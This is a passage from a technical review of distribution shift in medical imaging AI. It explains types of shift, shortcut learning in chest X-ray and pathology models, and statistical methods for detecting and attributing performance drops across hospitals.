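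Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, examined the features that the pathology model Phikon-v2 produces for lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals. When an algorithm grouped the patches by these features, the groups matched the hospital at 0.46 and the presence of cancer at 0.00, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the hospitals used the same type of scanner, and their patches formed a single cloud even though they came from three laboratories. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and their patches formed separate clouds. The scanner therefore seems to affect this model's features more than the laboratory's staining does.

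The usual remedies are to convert all images to a common resolution and brightness scale, or to vary the colours artificially during training. Acquisition shift does not always cause many errors, though. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* deliberately varied the stain and the scanner for slides of soft-tissue tumours and found that several foundation models still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

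### Case mix and the way a disease shows itself

Suppose the public hospital's patients are older and have more chronic illness than the clinic's. If the image causes the label, only P(Z) changes, which Castro and colleagues call population shift. This is fairly harmless in principle because a radiologist would label any given image the same way in both places, so P(Y|X) is unchanged and a model that has learned it well remains correct. The model may still make errors on kinds of patients that the training data barely included, because it has to extrapolate.

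If the disease causes the image, the same change in patients can alter P(Z|Y), the distribution of anatomy among people with and without the disease. For example, many of the hospital's uninfected patients may have joints inflamed by arthritis. The clinic's model has learned that inflamed joints are usually infected, so it flags these patients as infected.

A test across countries suggests how large such losses could be. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) trained a model on photographs of the retina from Thailand to detect swelling at its centre. AUROC fell from 0.902 in Thailand to 0.731 in Australia. Differences between human readers are unlikely to explain the drop, because the labels came from a separate scan that measures thickness, with a cut-off of 300 micrometres. Retraining on Australian data raised the Australian AUROC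 only to 0.816, which suggests that the Australian images were also harder. The patients differed, but the cameras may have too, so case mix is only a plausible cause.

Castro and colleagues use the name manifestation shift for a change in P(Z|Y), where the disease itself looks different. In a likely example, Azizi and colleagues trained a model to find cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes of breast-cancer patients, then tested it on lymph nodes from bowel-cancer patients in Graz, Austria. The label "metastasis" was the same, but the cells came from a different organ. AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.876, and retraining on the Graz slides raised it to 0.958. The original model evidently did worse because it had never learned what the Graz slides showed, not because they were harder to classify. Reweighting the breast-cancer slides could not have supplied that information. Without strong assumptions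 about how the appearance changed, developers need labelled examples of the new form.

### Annotation

Annotation shift changes P(Y|X), so the same image receives different labels in different datasets. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe an example from three American sources of chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their software labelled an X-ray from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York as pneumonia whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility. The labels from the NIH and Indiana University were stricter. A model trained at Mount Sinai therefore learns to give a high score to a faint shadow that might be pneumonia, but at the NIH that score counts as a false positive.

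Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Zech and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the labelling rule and partly to sicker patients, but their data can't separate the two. The only dependable remedy is to relabel at least part of one dataset under another's rule. Better scanners or more training images would not help, because the datasets would still label pneumonia by different rules.

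### Prevalence

If the disease causes the image and only P(Y) changes, the model's probabilities are wrong in a predictable way and simple arithmetic can correct them. With odds defined as p/(1−p), the correction is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new site / odds of disease at the old site)

In the earlier blood-marker example, infection prevalence was 2% at the clinic and 10% at the hospital. At the clinic, a patient with a raised marker had a 0.14 probability of infection, or odds of 0.163. The overall odds of infection were 0.0204 at the clinic and 0.111 at the hospital, a ratio of 5.44. Multiplying 0.163 by this ratio gives odds of 0.89, or a probability of 0.47, which is the correct figure for a hospital patient with a raised marker. This correction requires only the hospital's infection rate, not new images.

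Now suppose the image causes the label. A model predicts whether a dermatologist will call a mole suspicious, and the share of suspicious moles rises from 2% to 10% because the new clinic sees more large, irregular ones. If the model correctly gives a particular photograph a probability of 0.14, that probability is still correct at the new clinic, and the same correction would wrongly raise it to 0.47. A model that has learned P(Y|X) well needs no correction. If the model is too simple to fit every kind of mole, developers can retrain it with more weight on the kinds that the new clinic sees often, which requires unlabelled photographs from that clinic. Positive labels became five times as common in both examples, so developers can't choose the remedy from the label counts alone and have to know how the labels were made.

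*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous growth in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. About 5% of the public training images showed cancerous growth, but the organisers scored the programs on a test set with one cancerous image for every 100 normal ones. A program that flags 90% of the cancerous images and 10% of the normal ones would have a precision (the share of flagged images that are cancerous) of 0.33 on the training set and 0.08 on the test set.

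One team's program had nearly equal AUROCs in two evaluations, 0.832 and 0.820, but its precision at 90% sensitivity was 0.015 in the first and 0.163 in the second. A difference in prevalence alone could produce a gap that large. If a program detects 90% of growths and wrongly flags 59% of normal images, its precision is 0.015 with one growth per 100 normal images and about 0.18 with one per seven, the ratio in the full test set. Another team adjusted its program's probabilities for the expected 1:100 mix. This makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't reduce the number of false alarms at a given sensitivity.

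### How patients enter the dataset

Even if two hospitals had identical patients, their datasets could differ because they included different cases. Castro and colleagues write S = 1 for an included case, so developers see P(X,Y|S=1) instead of P(X,Y). Discarding poor images has an effect similar to acquisition shift, while selecting cases by diagnosis, as hospital admission does, causes prevalence shift. At Mount Sinai, 80% of the X-rays of known type came from portable machines, which are mostly used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, which probably explains much of the gap in pneumonia rates between the two datasets.

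Inclusion that depends on both the image and the diagnosis is more dangerous, because it can create an association that does not exist among patients. For example, a collection might contain 1,000 photographs of moles, 200 of them blurred, with melanoma in 10% of both the sharp and the blurred ones. A curator discards the blurred photographs of harmless moles but keeps every melanoma because melanomas are scarce. This leaves 800 sharp photographs, 80 of them showing melanoma, and 20 blurred ones, all showing melanoma. A model trained on this dataset can learn to treat blur as a sign of melanoma, and testing it on a random split of the same dataset won't reveal the problem.

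### Shortcuts: pneumonia and COVID-19

Like blur in that example, the hospital itself can become a shortcut if the image reveals where it was taken and the disease is more common at one hospital than another. Both were true in the study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai together and kept Indiana's 3,807 X-rays for external validation. AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana.

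The model that scored 0.931 on the combined test set reached only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The combined score is higher because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. Given the prevalence at each hospital, about 73% of the pairs in the combined test set match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not. A model can order all of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking patients solely on their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUROC of 0.861.

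They then tested the effect directly by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall prevalence of 5%, and only the split of positive cases between the hospitals changed. They trained a network on each set and tested it on held-out patients from the same set and on Indiana's patients.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Internal AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
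|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal, the internal and external scores were nearly the same. As prevalence became less equal, the internal score rose and the external score tended to fall. The rise is clear, but the fall is less certain because only 39 images in the external Indiana dataset showed pneumonia and the 95% intervals for the highest and lowest external scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

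A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. Cropping out the marker would not have been enough, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with inverted colours, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

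In a more extreme case, many early COVID-19 datasets took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all their other X-rays from another, so a model could get every answer right by recognising the source. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined models trained on such data. The researchers designed a network representative of those in dozens of papers and made small changes to it, eventually auditing hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. Performance stayed high on held-out images from the original dataset, but accuracy fell by half on an external one, according to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington.

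A drop like this does not by itself prove that a model used shortcuts, so the team mapped the most influential parts of each image and used generative networks to investigate which features mattered. The models often relied on text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position, instead of or in addition to the lungs. The team also trained models on a second dataset, whose images all came from one region and which they had expected to contain fewer shortcuts. The performance of those models fell by a similar amount on external data.

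Methods that weaken a shortcut usually compare sick and healthy patients from the same source. If a source has only sick patients, this comparison is impossible, and developers can't tell from the training data whether the disease or the source explains the label. They then need different data, whatever algorithm they use.

External validation can also fail to reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, those who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet.

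### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Foundation models can also be sensitive to the hospital, even though they learn from far more varied data than the networks in those two experiments. Their pretraining rewards them for capturing any recurring pattern in the images, including those produced by a laboratory's stain or scanner. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, January 2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier using features from one of the models, Phikon-v2, could identify the centre with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

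They also traced how the signature leads to wrong diagnoses. Their classifier gave each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours, the patches with the most similar features. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so the classifier was matching patches by centre and giving them the wrong cancer type as a result.

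More recent models still carry these signatures. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models with PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all of them. The hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

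Their robustness index is the share of neighbouring patches that match on diagnosis, counting only neighbours that share either the diagnosis or the hospital, but not both. A score of 1 would mean that every counted neighbour has the same diagnosis but comes from a different hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench (2025)* cites scores from this work between 0.463 and 0.877, and a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. Standardising the stains and correcting the features for each hospital reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them.

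A model can encode the hospital without letting it decide the diagnosis. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore measured which of the two has more influence on each patch. They took the average distance d₁ to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and the average distance d₂ to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. The margin is:

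(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

The margin is negative when the hospital has more influence than the diagnosis. Across twenty pathology models, the share of lymph-node patches with a margin of zero or below ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. All twenty models identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.91, and so did a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Grisi and colleagues then trained classifiers on data in which they gradually tied the diagnosis to the hospital. Foundation models with higher median margins lost less performance. The rank correlation was 0.88 on patches from the training hospitals and 0.64 on patches from unfamiliar hospitals. A weaker correlation is expected at unfamiliar hospitals because they differ in other ways besides the planted shortcut.

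Further training can weaken the signature considerably. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten foundation models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains, and the average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. For Phikon-v2, the agreement between feature groups and hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while agreement with cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning, so memorising their stains can't explain the improvement. Results varied, and the older Phikon model reached only 0.24 on the same lymph-node data. A high index doesn't guarantee accurate diagnoses at a new hospital, so external validation is still necessary.

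### Several differences at once

The label "hospital" covers all of these differences. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their centre labels combine scanners, stains and ways of preserving tissue. Correcting better for scanner differences will not help much if the important difference was how long the tissue spent in preservative.

Azizi and colleagues trained a skin model on photographs from an American teledermatology service, labelled by a panel of dermatologists, and tested it on cases from Australian skin-cancer clinics, labelled by biopsy. The share of cases with the correct condition among the model's top three answers fell from 93% to 76%. The country, the patients, the mix of conditions and the source of the labels had all changed. By the editing test, the direction of cause had also changed, because the dermatologists' labels depended on the photographs and the biopsy labels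 did not. Retraining on Australian data raised the share to 86%, but this does not identify the cause of the drop, because the model could have adapted to any of these differences.

A similar problem arose in RARE25. One team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the public images but only 0.771 on a separate development set. The competition report links the drop to differences in imaging conditions and centres. But the public images came from two hospitals and the organisers' private ones from twelve. Some private images also came from experts following a fixed protocol, and some public images had compression artefacts absent from the test images. Any of these differences could plausibly explain the drop, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which did.

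A model's performance can also drop between datasets from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues had a COVID-19 model with an AUROC of 0.76 on patients from one institution and 0.67 on another set from the same institution that extended eleven months later. Part of this drop may be due to a lucky split of the original data that raised the first score, rather than to changes in the virus or the patients. As one of their checks, the team divided the original data in 200 different ways to test this.

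A controlled experiment can provide stronger evidence by changing one thing at a time. Rescanning the same glass slides on a second machine keeps the patients, disease and labels fixed, so any change in the model's answers must come from the scanning. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) do something similar digitally by shifting the stain in existing images towards measured targets. They note that evaluations rarely link a change in performance to a specific, measurable property of the stain. Researchers can change the stain or scanner while keeping the patients the same, but they can't do this for case mix or the form of the disease. For those causes, they have to compare groups of patients who may also differ in other ways.

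## How is distribution shift measured, and how is a drop traced to it?

The public hospital usually can't run a controlled experiment on the clinic's knee model. It has a dataset from the clinic, a dataset from its own patients, and the model's score on each, which is lower for its own patients. It has to use these to work out how different the two groups of patients are and how much of the drop in score that difference explains.

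### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

One way to measure the difference is to train a second model to guess which dataset each patient came from. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tried this on 130,486 photographs of the retina from several hospitals in California. The steps are:

1. Label every development image 0 and every external image 1, whatever the diagnosis.
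2. Set aside part of each dataset and train a network on the rest to predict these labels.
3. Run the network on the images set aside, and find the difference between its average scores for the two datasets.
4. Shuffle the 0s and 1s among those images many times and recalculate the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the datasets differ.

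If both datasets come from the same distribution, no network can do better than guess which one a new image came from, and shuffling the dataset labels makes no real difference. With a 95% cut-off, about 5% of tests on such datasets will still report a shift. A hospital that tested weekly would expect two or three false alarms a year if its data never shifted.

The classifier's AUROC also roughly measures the distance between the datasets, from 0.5 when they are indistinguishable to 1 when they are completely separate. Rafferty and Rajan's network for identifying the source of a chest X-ray was such a classifier.

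Statisticians who work with tables of clinical variables use the same idea. In 2015 Debray and colleagues proposed a three-step framework for external validation. Researchers first fit a "membership model", a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient belongs to the development sample or the external one. They then measure the clinical model's performance on the external sample, and use the membership model to interpret the result. According to *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation*, the framework should help researchers judge whether a model is usable in the clinic or merely reproducible.

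*Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* applies the framework to models that predict long sick leave. Its membership model uses gender, all the predictors in the clinical models, and the outcome. A c-statistic (another name for AUROC) near 0.5 means the two samples have a similar case mix. The external test then mainly measures reproducibility, which *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* defines as valid predictions in a population very similar to the original. If the c-statistic is high, the test measures transportability, meaning valid predictions in a related but different population.

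The c-statistic is less informative for images because networks can identify the source of nearly every X-ray or heart trace. It is close to 1 for many pairs of hospitals, so it can't show which of those pairs differ more.

### Comparing features and outputs

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two datasets without training a classifier. It starts from a similarity score k for any two images a and b, calculated from their features:

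k(a,b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

The score is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. A common choice for σ, which sets the scale, is the median distance between images. If x and x′ are two different development images, and y and y′ two different external ones, then:

MMD² = average k(x,x′) + average k(y,y′) − 2 × average k(x,y)

Suppose pairs of images from the same dataset have an average similarity of 0.6, whichever dataset they come from. If pairs from different datasets also average 0.6, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If they average only 0.4, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. Shuffling the dataset labels, as in the classifier test, shows whether a value that large could easily arise by chance.

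A third option is to compare the clinical model's own outputs on the two datasets, which requires no extra training. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of patients in each dataset who score below a given value. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any value. If 70% of the clinic's patients and 50% of the hospital's score below 0.2, and the gap is no larger at any other value, the statistic is 0.20. A model with 20 classes requires 20 tests, so to avoid false alarms researchers usually apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each class then needs a p-value below 0.25%, which makes a shift in a single rare class harder to detect.

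### Measuring how unusual one patient is

Those methods compare whole datasets. To find out which patients are unfamiliar to the model, a hospital needs a distance for each one. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient's features x lie from the development average μ, taking into account how the features vary together, which the covariance matrix Σ describes:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

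Suppose two blood markers usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A patient with both markers two standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. If one marker is instead two standard deviations below average, the distance is 8.9, although each value on its own is no more unusual than before.

An autoencoder can capture more complicated patterns. It is a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on development data, it reconstructs familiar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a distance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues prefer this to a membership model for two reasons. In their simulations, logistic regression sometimes rated points far from the development data as more similar to it than closer points. Testing a new hospital with a membership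 model also requires the development data each time, whereas the clinic could train one autoencoder and share it without sharing patient records.

No natural boundary separates similar from dissimilar patients, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues calculate the distance for every development patient and set the cut-off at the 90th percentile. The most distant tenth of the development patients therefore also count as dissimilar.

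### How many images a test needs

The smaller the difference, the more images a test needs to detect it. A simple comparison of two averages that differ by d standard deviations needs about 16/d² patients from each dataset to detect the difference 80% of the time, or about 63 patients if d is 0.5 and 1,570 if d is 0.1.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared the three kinds of test on small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They altered the pictures in ways such as adding noise, rotating them or removing one class, and counted how often each test detected the shift. The table shows the average detection rate across all the changes for different numbers of altered pictures.

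| Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's outputs | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MMD on autoencoder features | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell datasets apart | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The classifier did worst on small samples, partly because it needs half the pictures for training. Removing pictures of one class, a kind of prevalence shift, was hard to detect. The output test detected it 7% of the time with 100 pictures and 70% of the time with 10,000, averaged over different degrees of removal.

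On retinal photographs, Koch and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with the classifier best overall. They trained it on a separate set of 100 to 30,000 images per dataset, so it had more than a few images to learn from. With 100 training images and about 50 test images from each dataset, it always detected a change to photographs too poor to interpret. With 1,000 training images and 50 test images, it detected a change to patients who also had other eye diseases 97% of the time. It detected a change to photographs of only adequate quality 47% of the time with 50 test images and 96% of the time with 200.

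A change from both sexes to women only was much harder to detect. With 1,000 training images, the detection rate stayed between 4% and 8%, about the false-alarm rate, for every test size. With 30,000 training images and 500 test images, it reached 79%. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from these photographs, so the network had to learn a very faint signal. A hospital with a few hundred images can't conclude from a negative test that its patients resemble those in the development data.

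Large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a harmless shift can be statistically significant. With 10,000 test images, a classifier that identifies the source correctly just 51% of the time is significantly better than guessing. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that was supposedly split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Based on their check of the model's accuracy, the researchers classed the shift as harmless.

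### Identifying the kind of shift

The rankings also differ because each test is sensitive to different changes. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) examined this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. When they changed the prevalence of disease, tests on the model's outputs worked best, because more sick patients means more high scores. When they changed the scanner for mammograms and tested 250 examinations, the output test detected 25% of the shifts, while MMD on features from any trained network detected at least 80%. Output tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients.

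How well MMD worked also depended on which network supplied the features. The clinical model's own features worked poorly for subtle changes, probably because its training favored discarding information that did not help the diagnosis. Features from networks trained without labels worked better, even when those networks were trained only on ordinary photographs.

Roschewitz and colleagues use this contrast to identify the kind of shift without any diagnoses from the new hospital. They distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift, their term for a change in the images caused by different scanners or patients. They start with a reference set of images from the data on which the model was validated, and proceed as follows:

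1. Compare both the outputs and the features with those of the new images. If neither differs significantly, stop.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the reference images to match that prevalence, and compare the features again. If they no longer differ, the cause is prevalence shift.
4. If the features still differ, covariate shift is present. Compare the outputs again. If resampling has removed a difference in the outputs, prevalence shift is present too.

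With 500 new images, the procedure correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time and scanner shifts 89% of the time. It needed 1,000 images to reach 85% for mixtures of prevalence and covariate shift.

The paper defines prevalence shift as a change in P(Y) that leaves P(Y|X) the same, but the method relies on the usual definition, in which P(X|Y) stays the same. Resampling the reference images changes the number from each class without changing how each class looks. P(Y|X) changes with prevalence, as the blood-marker example showed.

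The procedure can't distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of patient, since both change the features. A new scanner could also look like a change in prevalence. If it raised most scores, step 2 would probably overestimate the number of sick patients, and the procedure might report a mixture when only the scanner had changed.

### A large shift can be harmless

None of these distances measures how much a model's performance will drop. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) demonstrates this with PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text. Without further training, the model classified patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they contained tumour. The patches came from the five hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner and served as the reference,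 while the other two each used a different scanner. Half the patches from each source showed tumour, so prevalence did not vary.

To make the distances comparable, they drew batches of 5,000 patches from the reference hospitals and measured how far each batch lay from the full reference set. They then drew 20 batches from each outside hospital and divided each batch's distance by this baseline.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
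|---|---|---|
| MMD, as a multiple of the baseline | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance, as a multiple of the baseline | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUROC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Hospitals 4 and 5 were both very different from the reference hospitals, but performance dropped only at hospital 4. Hospital 5 had twice the Mahalanobis distance and a slightly higher AUROC than the reference hospitals.

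The way PathGen-CLIP makes predictions helps explain how this is possible. It turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, z, and compares z with similar lists for two phrases, one describing tumour tissue and one describing normal tissue. With only two options, the predicted probability depends on a single combination of those 512 numbers:

z · (t_tumour − t_normal)

If a new scanner changes z but not this combination, every prediction stays the same, however large the change. MMD and the Mahalanobis distance count changes in all directions, including those that don't affect the model's predictions.

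Guan and Zhou also tracked the model's confidence, measured by how far its probabilities were from 0.5. Confidence fell at hospital 4 and rose at hospital 5, as did performance. But the 40 batches came from only two hospitals, so they amount to two observations. A model can also be confident and wrong, for example when it relies on a shortcut.

The same mismatch appears for individual images, since an image from an unfamiliar scanner may still be easy to classify. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) studies a main model that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. Networks trained to recognise the scanner were the best at detecting images from other hospitals, but the uncertainty of networks trained on fetal anatomy was generally a better guide to which images the main model should decline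 to classify.

Annotation shift can also cause errors without any measurable shift in the images. If two hospitals have identical X-rays but different rules for labelling pneumonia, no comparison of images or model outputs can detect the difference.

A shift can be obvious without reducing accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues found when they trained a model on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects from the other. Detecting harm therefore usually takes some labels. They suggest training a classifier to tell the original images from the new ones, labelling the images it most confidently identifies as new, and checking the clinical model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. Because the method selects the most unusual images, it works better as a warning than as an estimate of average accuracy.

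### How much of a drop comes from the mix of patients?

Suppose the clinic's patients are 80% easy cases, which the knee model gets right 95% of the time, and 20% hard cases, which it gets right 70% of the time. Its accuracy at the clinic is:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

At the public hospital, 40% of patients are easy and 60% hard. If the model does as well as before on each kind of patient, its accuracy there will be:

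0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.80

The change in mix alone costs 0.10. If the hospital measures an accuracy of 0.74, the other 0.06 must have another explanation.

The same calculation works with many kinds of patient. Let p(x) be the share of patients of type x in the development data, q(x) their share in the external data, and a(x) the model's accuracy on them in the development data. The accuracy to expect if only the mix changes is:

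Σ q(x) a(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × a(x)

The right-hand side averages over development patients, weighting each by the density ratio q(x)/p(x). In the example, easy patients have a weight of 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 and hard patients have a weight of 0.60/0.20 = 3. Of 1,000 clinic patients, the model gets 760 easy cases and 140 hard ones right. Their weights add up to 760 × 0.5 + 140 × 3 = 800. Dividing by 1,000, the total weight of all the patients, again gives 0.80.

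With images or dozens of clinical variables, nobody can count how many patients of each type there are. But the classifier that tells the datasets apart can supply the weights. If it gives a patient a probability π(x) of coming from the external data, then:

q(x)/p(x) = π(x)/(1 − π(x)) × (number of development patients / number of external patients)

If the example has 1,000 patients from each place, 600 of the 800 hard patients come from the hospital. A perfect classifier would therefore give each hard patient a 0.75 probability of coming from the hospital, and 0.75/0.25 = 3, the same weight as before. Measuring the actual accuracy of 0.74 requires diagnoses from the hospital, but calculating the expected accuracy of 0.80 does not.

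If the disease causes the image and only prevalence has changed, the weights should depend on the diagnosis instead. The knee model had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in the earlier table. Its accuracy would then be 0.898 at the clinic, where 2% of patients are infected, and 0.890 at the hospital, where 10% are, so prevalence alone would explain very little of a fall to 0.74.

### Dividing the rest of the drop

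The unexplained 0.06 could arise in different ways that give the same overall accuracy of 0.74. The model's accuracy might have fallen by 0.06 on both kinds of patient, to 0.89 on easy patients and 0.64 on hard ones. Or it might have stayed at 0.95 on easy patients and fallen from 0.70 to 0.60 on hard ones.

In the second case, the size of each part also depends on the order of the calculation. If the mix changes first, it accounts for 0.10 of the drop, and the lower accuracy on hard patients accounts for 0.06. If accuracy on hard patients changes first, while they are still 20% of the total, overall accuracy falls by only 0.02, from 0.90 to 0.88, and the change in mix accounts for the other 0.14. Both calculations are correct, but a hospital could draw quite different conclusions from them.

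Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle this by comparing the model's accuracy at the two sites on a third, shared mix of patients. It gives the most weight to patients who are common in both datasets:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In the example, the shared mix is 64% easy and 36% hard. The full drop of 0.16 then has three parts.

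| What changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's mix to shared mix | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.040 |
| Clinic's accuracies to hospital's accuracies | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.036 |
| Shared mix to hospital's mix | 0.824 | 0.740 | 0.084 |

A large loss in the top row means the new site has more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict but who are well represented in the development data. Retraining with more weight on those patients may help. The middle row measures a change in P(Y|X), where similar patients have different outcomes or labels at the two sites. Correcting for this may require new labelled data or a variable that the model lacks. A large loss in the bottom row means the model does badly on patients who were rare or absent in the development data, so developers need to collect data from more of these patients.

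Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that uses American census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew the correct answer. The table shows the estimated loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Situation | More hard but familiar people | Changed P(Y\|X) | Rare or unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia without data on education, tested in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
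| Trained only on people aged 25 or under, tested on everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under, tested on everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method found the right cause each time. In the Maryland example, the model had no information about education, which affects employment and tends to be higher there. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In the last example, the training data included some older people, and reweighting them raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

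The method also showed why domain-adversarial training, a popular remedy, failed on satellite images. This training teaches a network to produce features that a classifier can't use to tell the two datasets apart. It cut the loss from differences in the features from 7.4 percentage points to 1.7. But the loss from a changed relationship between features and labels rose from about zero to 5.3, and the model did no better on the new images overall.

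### Heart-valve patients at five Dutch hospitals

Azizmalayeri and colleagues divided a performance drop in a similar way on real clinical data. Their model estimates the risk of death within 30 days of transcatheter aortic valve implantation, which replaces a heart valve without open surgery. The model is a logistic regression, but the method for dividing the drop also works for deep networks. Using data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals, they trained the model on four hospitals at a time and tested it on the fifth.

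They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better. Because the score is an average over patients, a hospital's overall score is the average of its patient groups' scores, weighted by group size.

In the knee example, the weights made the clinic's patients resemble the hospital's. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did the reverse, weighting the external patients so that as a group they resembled the development data. If a model does badly on the external data but well after this weighting, the mix of patients probably caused the poor performance. They also used the autoencoder's cut-off to divide each hospital's patients into similar and dissimilar groups.

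| Hospital left out | Gap between internal and external score | Gap after matching | Share of dissimilar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | smaller or gone | substantial |
| 2 | little or none | not applicable | small |
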